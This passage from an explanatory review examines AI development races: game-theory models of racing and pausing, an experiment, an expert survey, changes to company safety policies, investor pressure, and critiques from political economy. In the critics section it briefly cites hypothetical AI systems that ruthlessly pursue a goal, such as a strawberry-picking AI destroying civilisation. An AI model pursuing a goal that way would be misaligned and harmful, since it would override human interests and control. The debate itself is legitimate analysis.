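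When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each sees immediately what the other does, both stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. Too little trust can have the same result, because neither firm stops if each thinks it likely enough that the other never will. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse, because it gives a firm a reason to wait until it has seen its rival stop.

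In the later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. A firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and the risk usually grows with the gap. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's capability.

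The question is whether the firms will race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability stays level with safety. The answer depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as the changing danger they face when both race:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
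- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both keep level with safety, so a joint slowdown lowers each firm's growth rate by 0.5. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α = 1, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed. If the effective hazard is 0.9, slowing down is worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if only one does.

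The paper calculates the payoffs for a firm with a small lead and a rival that always races. For each unit of its initial profits, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down. In this middle range, a company may be right that it has to race because the others are racing, but it would be equally right to slow down if the others did, so the technology and the profits alone don't determine the outcome.

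Faster progress on safety (a higher g) makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh take g as fixed, but in practice governments and companies can change it by funding more or less safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that counted the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

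Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, pacing may therefore survive only if rivals see progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but they model a different kind of information. Their teams learn about fixed capabilities and then choose their safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how their rivals are behaving and can respond, so the threat of a response discourages cheating.

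### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan models how racing affects the length and risk of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research effort at the level best for the three together, the period would last 69 months, with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe.

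The difference comes from how a laboratory weighs one more month of delay. By waiting, it loses 0.25% because it receives its payoff later and about 2.5% because its odds of winning the commercial prize get worse, for a total of about 2.75%. Because of the hazard externality, it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it accepts the delay only if this cuts the cumulative danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, everyone arrives together and nobody's odds change, so a cut of 0.25% is enough.

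Gan also removes the two pressures one at a time. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33% if each laboratory still competes for the prize but counts all the danger it adds. The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. Because the two pressures multiply each other, no single figure gives the share of the danger that is due to competition.

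The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A shared rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would lower the three-laboratory figure to 47%.

Gan tests several alternatives to a binding rule on speed:

- **One laboratory slows down alone.** If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, only 27% of the improvement that the common rule brings.
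- **Every laboratory does more safety work.** This is the most that voluntary audits such as those in the White House accord could achieve in the model. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%. The laboratories undo part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the figure is 4.1%.
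- **Everyone publishes capability findings at once.** Nobody can get ahead, and each laboratory's research moves all of them closer to the danger. They therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to.

Real open-source releases would do less than the last result suggests, because they come with delays, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read what companies publish. The result for a single careful laboratory is also less encouraging than the advice from UChicago Harris. Bueno de Mesquita's team there expects competitors to slow down in response to a convincing commitment, but in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. Rivals may speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory would have anyway. Gan holds each laboratory's safety share fixed, so the model cannot test Anthropic's hope of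 a race to the top.

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes these figures as illustrative, and they are not forecasts. The common rule is close to a ban, since it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. AI still advances in the model because computing power doubles every six months and research effort has strongly diminishing returns. Halving capability research from 50% to 25% of computing power delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1.

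The most serious limitation is that Gan sets the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed. With the other inputs as they are, impatience and the uncounted danger explain only a small part of that speed, and the model includes nothing but competition for the prize to explain the rest. Real laboratories might move that fast for other reasons, for example because their leaders think the danger is much lower or want the benefits of AI sooner, but the calculation would still attribute their speed to competition. It therefore cannot show that competition causes the speed, only what would follow if it did.

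The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, that share, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 11.8%, impatience and the uncounted danger alone would push the laboratories past the assumed speed, so the contest accounts for none of the gap. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but it could still be far below 75%.

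### What each model leaves open to policy

In all these models, the reward for getting ahead accounts for much of the risk. Removing it makes the uninformed teams in the 2013 model take complete precautions, makes the firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop sooner, and cuts the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75% to 12%. Yet none of these modellers explains why the reward is as large as it is. Gan comes closest, remarking that arriving first matters less if customers can switch to a later AI model. A rule that made switching easier would then slow the race in Gan's model without limiting anyone's research. Studying such a rule properly would require modelling the customers, which Gan does not do.

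| Model | What the modellers hold fixed | What policy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The prize; every team's decision to enter; the trade-off between safety and speed; the absence of law | Enmity; the number of teams; what they know; to some extent, the research path |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A very large reward for being first | The number of firms; their resources; binding commitments; a cautious public project |
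| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop for good | Two firms; the profits from a lead; the danger at each level of technology | How quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped; how far the firms trust each other |
| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that can change speed | Two firms; the profits from a lead; the speed of safety progress | How soon rivals can see unreleased models |
| Gan | The prize; the growth of computing power; the danger at full speed; the assumed racing speed | A common limit on research; the number of laboratories; publication of findings; the share of computing power spent on safety |

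## Do competition and investor pressure make AI developers less careful?

In the previous section's models, developers are careless because being first is rewarded. Safety strategists and their critics mostly agree that real developers respond to competition this way, but they disagree about whether anyone can change it. Both sides assert that competition has this effect more confidently than the evidence warrants. The evidence is mainly an online experiment, a survey of experts, and the companies' own conduct and explanations.

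### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through the platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points, with Player A's shown first:

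| | Player B is Safe | Player B is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player A is Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player A is Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

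The table compares the results with what a pair could expect from a nine-round race if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices (from round 2) | Points each if both always Safe | Points each if both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both players did slightly better if they both always rushed than if they were both always careful. At 60% and 90%, always rushing wiped out most of their earnings, but each player still had a strong reason to rush a little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and even at a maximum risk of 90% it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

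The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they rushed. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members rushed more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in rushing was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

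The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. The clearest is that people tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, depending on the regression. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline, the odds that someone who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were only about a third higher after an opponent's Unsafe choice, and the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

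The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant without an adjustment for first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

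Every participant competed with a rival for the same prize. Without a comparison group that worked alone or competed for less, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. The researchers acknowledge that they held competition constant, yet they recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone else too. The researchers cite older tournament experiments that bear more directly on the question. In those experiments, people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

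### What the experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tying it with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe of 24 risks. If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical and cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at 7%.

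These figures measure the opinions of specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The researchers also defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts estimated how much harm such a race would do without being asked whether competition has that effect.

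The drop from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts think people can reduce the danger. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers left "pragmatic" precautions vague, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies' actions are more direct evidence, although companies choose how to explain them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

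Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

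Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by the whole industry. It said governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against state hackers as "currently not possible".

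Anthropic withdrew the pledge and named competitors as a reason. It is reasonable to infer that competitors caused the withdrawal, but this isn't established. Anthropic had promised to stop and wait if nobody could yet build a safeguard, so the difficulty of building one explains the change only if the company was no longer willing to wait. Anthropic says it was unwilling because of its rivals, but a company that simply wanted to keep growing could have said the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that "competitive pressures" oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong, and he reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word.

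The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close rival is careless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

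### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic had also said in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework singled out this clause. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

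Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

These clauses show what companies have reserved the right to do, though a company may never use that right. Like the copying in the experiment, they make each developer's care depend partly on what others do. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. But conditional rules can also support restraint, as in the models where firms stop once they see their rivals stop.

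Hurried testing would be stronger evidence, because it concerns what developers did rather than what they might do. When OpenAI published the revised framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Shorter reviews may be less careful, but OpenAI was also automating its tests, which would save time without necessarily lowering standards. The reports are about how long the reviews took, so the motive has to be inferred.

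### Investors as a separate pressure

Competition and investor pressure are separate reasons for an AI laboratory to avoid delay. A rival may get ahead of a laboratory that waits, and even one funded entirely by gifts could fear that. Delay also postpones revenue while the bills keep coming, so a laboratory with no rivals would still have to satisfy its investors.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. That is about six times the $131 billion the company has on hand. Anthropic isn't short of money today, since it has raised $141 billion and is profitable, but it will need much more revenue or more capital to meet the commitments. If every laboratory agreed to slow down, Anthropic could stop worrying about being overtaken but would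 still have to meet them.

Competition and investor pressure limit boards even when they have full legal authority. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The staff may have acted as much out of loyalty to him as to protect the value of their shares. Either way, the board learned that it could not use its power without risking the company.

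In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. It can still formally order a costly delay, but there is no longer a cap on the profits the other owners could lose from one.

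Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation too. Delaware law requires such a company's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A board may therefore give up profit for safety, but only shareholders can sue if it fails to balance these interests.

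Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the company's public mission in its governance. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

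Outside shareholders would then have little direct control after a listing, but they could still affect decisions through the share price, which determines how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth. If the trust tried to force an expensive delay, the people able to overrule it would have their own wealth to protect as well as the company's plans. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told, but it doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

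These arrangements show how investors could make a developer less careful, but they are not evidence that a developer has weakened its safeguards because investors asked it to.

### Evidence on the other side

Some companies have taken precautions while facing competition and done well. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It says it did so alone and at reasonable cost, which implies a low alignment tax, but it warns that safeguards for more capable models may cost far more.

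Companies also copy one another's precautions. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that some developers have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. This is what Anthropic's leaders meant by a race to the top, but clauses that let a company relax its precautions in response to competitors may have spread in the same way. Anthropic had such a clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had theirs by April 2025, though this order does not prove that they copied Anthropic.

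Evidence that customers pay for safety is harder to find. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for a listing in June 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about a year after activating the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's growth is compatible with customers paying for safety, but they may have just wanted the most capable models. Customers also have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A business will pay extra for a model that does not delete its files, but it gains little from one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

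OpenAI filed for a stock market listing a week after Anthropic, then postponed it. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing work on safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment". If safety was the reason, OpenAI gave up easier access to capital while its main rival went ahead. But *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) points to mounting losses, enormous computing costs and unstable valuations, any of which could have made waiting attractive. Delaying a share sale also doesn't delay any AI model, though it might make delaying one easier, since the company would not yet answer to public shareholders.

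### Separating competition from ambition and belief

A developer may hurry because its leaders want to be the ones who build powerful AI, or because they think the danger is small and the benefits are urgent. Either motive can lead to shorter tests and earlier releases, just as competition can, even when the developer has no rivals.

Researchers can isolate the effect of competition in an experiment by varying how much people compete. Fernández Domingos and Han could add one group who work alone for a fixed bonus, with the same risk of a setback, and another in which the winner gets 60 points and the loser 40. If people chose Unsafe less often in those groups, the difference would measure that effect.

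Nobody can assign companies to groups at random, but some events affect one motive much more than the others:

- **A rival is about to release a model.** If competition drives haste, developers should test comparable models for less time than when no such release is near.
- **A company secures several years of funding.** If investors drive haste, its testing should become more thorough. Researchers could also compare companies that depend on outside money with Google, which can pay for AI from its other businesses.
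- **Tests reveal more danger than the company expected.** Leaders who hurried because they thought the risk was low should slow down.

If a company kept rushing when it had no close rival, plenty of money and clear evidence of danger, that would suggest ambition was the cause. Anthropic's new policy makes part of this testable. If the company gained a clear lead and still released a highly capable model without the promised safety argument, it could no longer blame its competitors. A coordinated slowdown, like the one some AI leaders called for in 2026, would test other companies in the same way. To judge the results, outsiders would need to know when each company began testing a model, which tests it had finished by the release date, and who decided that those tests were enough.

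## What do critics from political economy object to?

Political economy is the study of how markets, law and political power shape one another. Writers in this tradition seldom deny that competition makes AI developers less careful. They object to the way people in AI safety explain the competition, and to what those people propose to do about it. Their arguments are of three kinds, which need different evidence:

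- Some critics say that safety researchers misidentify the cause of the danger. To establish this, a critic must show that a different economic arrangement would produce less of it.
- Some say that safety researchers consider too few remedies. A critic must then name a remedy that the researchers overlook and give some reason to think it would work.
- Some say that safety researchers help the AI companies, whether or not they mean to. Here a critic must show that warnings or forecasts changed what investors or governments did. Showing that the companies benefit from a belief is not enough.

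### Moloch and the market

In a podcast interview in spring 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had just organised an open letter asking for a six-month halt to advanced AI development, blamed the race between AI laboratories on Moloch. Moloch is an ancient god linked with child sacrifice, and Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition had made the name popular in AI safety. Tegmark said that Moloch tricks people into the race and that "we still have no choice but to fall for it", even though people see the trick.

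Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, found Tegmark's use of "Moloch" very strange. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, a blog post about their silence on capitalism, he complained that Tegmark had ignored both political economy and ordinary economics, either of which can explain why firms compete. To Carrigan, Tegmark sometimes seemed to use "Moloch" as another word for capitalist competition, and at other times to mean a real force in the social world, which he blamed for what people had chosen to do.

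If Carrigan is right, the Moloch explanation is a clear case of treating competition as a natural fact. Companies compete under laws on ownership, liability and investment, which legislators can amend. In the Moloch explanation, nobody wrote the rules, so someone who accepts it has no idea where to start changing things.

But Carrigan's evidence is a single interview. He ended by asking readers for other examples, and has since added a note that his thinking may have moved on. Tegmark does mention capitalism by name, and connects it with AI, in a podcast clip transcribed in Daily Kos' *If you worry about Late Capitalism worry about AI*. He was also campaigning for a pause, which would be pointless if people had no choice. Other safety researchers, such as Askell and colleagues, trace the pressure to missing liability and poor information, which reformers can address more directly than "Moloch"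 or "capitalism".

### Fears that describe companies

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) made a more radical argument about causes, that runaway AI is a fantasy based on real companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this plausible because they know start-ups that behave the same way, pursuing one goal, trying to destroy their competitors and resisting outside control.

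Chiang argued that Musk's AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's actions are a good idea. In his view, the people who run corporations have this ability, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, because they are expected to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's. He found it ironic that engineers hoped to align AI with human goals when society had not done the same with Facebook or Amazon.

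Chiang made two claims that need separate support. He supported the first, that companies behave like the imagined AI, with real cases, such as Uber persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducting the payments from their earnings. He gave much less support for the second, that superintelligent AI is not a real threat. He wrote that the idea was so vague that such an AI could just as well be a benevolent genie, and that a robot able to scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. His argument that the technology was weak has become much less convincing since 2017. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a software engineer who dreads hearing "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" because Anthropic's model Claude solves within minutes problems that have stumped his team.

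Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He pointed out that fusion power plants resemble stars, but that this is no reason to think nobody will ever build one. He also argued that the worry about AI could hardly have begun as a projection of Silicon Valley billionaires' own behaviour, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before the billionaires took it up.

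Alexander explained the resemblance differently. Corporations and advanced AI systems both optimise for a goal, and both can have information about what people value but no reason to act on it. If he is right, corporate misconduct is a small piece of evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, since it shows what can happen when something powerful pursues a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the same point in his newsletter post *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, where he writes that left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and that he finds this "not exactly reassuring".

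Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his subject was capitalism and that AI was only a way of looking at it. But Chiang did write that fears about AI do not reflect a real threat, so it was fair for Alexander to answer him. Alexander's reply shows that the comparison with companies does not refute the danger, but it gives little independent reason to believe in the danger. For that, he referred readers to another of his pages.

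### Profit as a cause of extinction

Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, accepts that AI could cause human extinction and argues that the pursuit of profit makes this more likely. The argument is roughly that an obedient artificial general intelligence would be the perfect, tireless worker. Its owner could make a fortune, while most of the risk would fall on people who never agreed to bear it. Building it costs billions, so even founders who do not care about money need investors, who then press for profit.

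His best evidence is how Google responded when OpenAI's technology began to threaten its search business. Google declared a "code red", adjusted how much risk it would accept and rushed out its chatbot Bard. Employees who opposed the release had called Bard "a pathological liar". This is more direct evidence than the clauses about competitors in companies' safety policies, because it shows a developer lowering its standards soon after a rival's move. But the danger then was false answers, and a company might be more careful with a model that could help build weapons.

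Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubts that good intentions matter much under such intense competition. Coming from a prominent safety researcher, the remark is evidence against the idea that the field overlooks commercial pressure. Lovely reports motives other than profit too. The developer Connor Leahy told him that some people are drawn to the thought of either ruling the earth or destroying it. Lovely nonetheless ends the article by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity".

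When he posted the article on the EA Forum, one commenter objected to that conclusion. The commenter agreed that competition under capitalism speeds up AI and makes safety harder, but denied that other systems would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. It also had serious safety failures, including the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl disaster. In China, the commenter added, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs or supplies part of its investment.

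Another commenter thought capitalism mattered more than this, because AI progress depends on accumulating computers, and under capitalism anyone who owns computers can keep the income from them. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of national income on computers, but the officials involved would have little to gain personally. The first commenter conceded that capitalism probably speeds up AI progress, but didn't think the effect was large enough to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about extinction.

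Lovely answered that he had described the present situation and made few claims about what another system would do. He mentioned that the philosopher David Chalmers had also told him that socialist societies would face strong pressure to build AGI. But he found it telling that all the leading laboratories were corporations. A firm gains directly if it can replace its workers, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support. Governments are also more likely to pay to reduce a risk to the public, while a firm will tend to leave the public to bear it.

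The Soviet example shows that abolishing private profit does not stop a state from developing dangerous technology when it has a powerful rival. It is weaker evidence on whether profit adds to the danger in an industry led by private firms. A government might build AI if firms did not, but it matters how much later. A ten-year delay would give researchers ten more years to work on safety, whereas changing the economic system would achieve little if the delay were only a year. Neither Lovely nor the two commenters estimated how long it would be. Lovely's article supports the claim that profit is one cause of haste, but not the stronger claim that capitalism is the cause.

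Lovely, like Chiang, compares AI to capitalism, and wrote that superhuman agents ruthlessly optimise for a reward. A commenter objected that present language models do not behave like this and that companies have little reason to build ruthless agents that would predictably harm them. Someone who predicts ruthless AI therefore has to show how it could arise by accident.

### Which remedies drop out

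Of these critics, Evgeny Morozov comes closest to arguing that AI safety thought treats competition as a natural fact. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a New York Times essay, he uses the term "A.G.I.-ism" for the belief that AGI is inevitable and, if made safe, good for everyone. He considers it an offshoot of neoliberalism, the political programme of markets, privatisation and deregulation that Margaret Thatcher defended by saying there was no alternative. According to Morozov, A.G.I.-ism shares three of neoliberalism's biases: that private actors outperform public ones, that "adapting to reality beats transforming it", and that efficiency matters more than social concerns.

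Morozov illustrates the bias towards adaptation with a scheme on a Chicago subway line. A technology venture thought that improving the service, for instance with more public funding, would be too difficult, so it offered passengers rewards for adapting to bad trains by avoiding peak hours. He sees the same reasoning in Sam Altman's worry about how quickly institutions can adapt to AI. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt, when they could have their own plans for improving human intelligence. He would prefer the government to fund a "Manhattan Project for culture and education".

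Most of the people Morozov quotes promote AI, including Altman, Bill Gates and the investor Marc Andreessen. He attributes much the same ideology to people who warn about AI, although he also mentions the letter that Tegmark organised, whose signatories evidently thought that someone could stop building it. His remedy of more libraries and scholarships might well do more for human intelligence than AGI would, but companies would still have the same reasons to build AGI.

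Lovely makes the complaint about remedies more specific in his book *Obsolete* (2026). As he explains in his newsletter, also called Obsolete, AI safety has a "narrow focus on technical solutions", and alignment is really a problem with four layers:

1. Technical: getting machines to do what people want.
2. Normative: wanting the right things.
3. Economic: competitors without regulation will do only as much alignment as helps them compete.
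4. Geopolitical: fear of foreign adversaries drives a race that fulfils itself.

Lovely concludes that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put most people out of work, and a society that decided not to build one would not need to solve the problem. He admits that he first looked for proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, such as a "pause button", before deciding that stopping was the only adequate answer. He had been judging a proposal's realism by how close it was to existing arrangements, which is what Unger complained about.

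The accusation of narrowness fits some technical researchers better than the whole field. Lovely himself reported in 2024 that one of the clearer messages from AI safety was to slow down. He also described a political remedy proposed by Yudkowsky, a treaty that would confine AI hardware to a few data centres under international supervision.

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier want almost the opposite of a pause. Their essay *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) distinguishes failings of the technology, such as models that confuse facts, from failings of the economic system around it. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let managers assign that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.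 The technology also doesn't require companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. As an alternative, they point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with public computers and hydropower.

Sanders and Schneier argue that pausing research, or having the government screen frontier models, would not solve the economic problems. They propose making companies pay AI's energy and environmental costs, taxing profits adequately, enforcing antitrust law and giving corporations duties to people beyond their majority shareholders. These measures are real alternatives to technical safety work, but they would affect the race in very different ways.

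In the earlier two-firm example, a 50% tax on profits would halve every payoff. Rushing would still earn a firm 5 units more than taking care, whatever its rival did, so both firms would still rush, although the government could put the money to good use. A wider duty on directors could work better. If they had to count all the accident losses their haste caused, both firms would take care, as they did under the court's liability rule. Antitrust enforcement could make matters worse if it created more frontier laboratories, which generally add to the danger in Gan's model.

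Sanders and Schneier themselves treat some competition as a natural fact. They write in the essay that China's success with openly released models shows the "futility" of any pledge to scale back deployment. They treat American market incentives as open to reform, but they take Chinese competition as given and don't consider whether the two countries could agree on limits.

### Who gains from inevitability

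The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that accepting the industry's plans as inevitable helps the companies that made them. Around 2012 it became clear that larger datasets and more computing power greatly improved AI models. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already had more of both than anyone else, so a contest to build the biggest model favoured them.

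The AI Now Institute's chapter *The AGI Mythology* describes how talk of inevitability could become self-fulfilling. Investors who believe that AGI is always just ahead keep paying for computing power, and governments that believe "if one company doesn’t achieve it, another will" have an excuse not to regulate. The publisher's description of Lovely's *Obsolete* likewise says that people let the project go ahead partly because they believe nobody can stop it.

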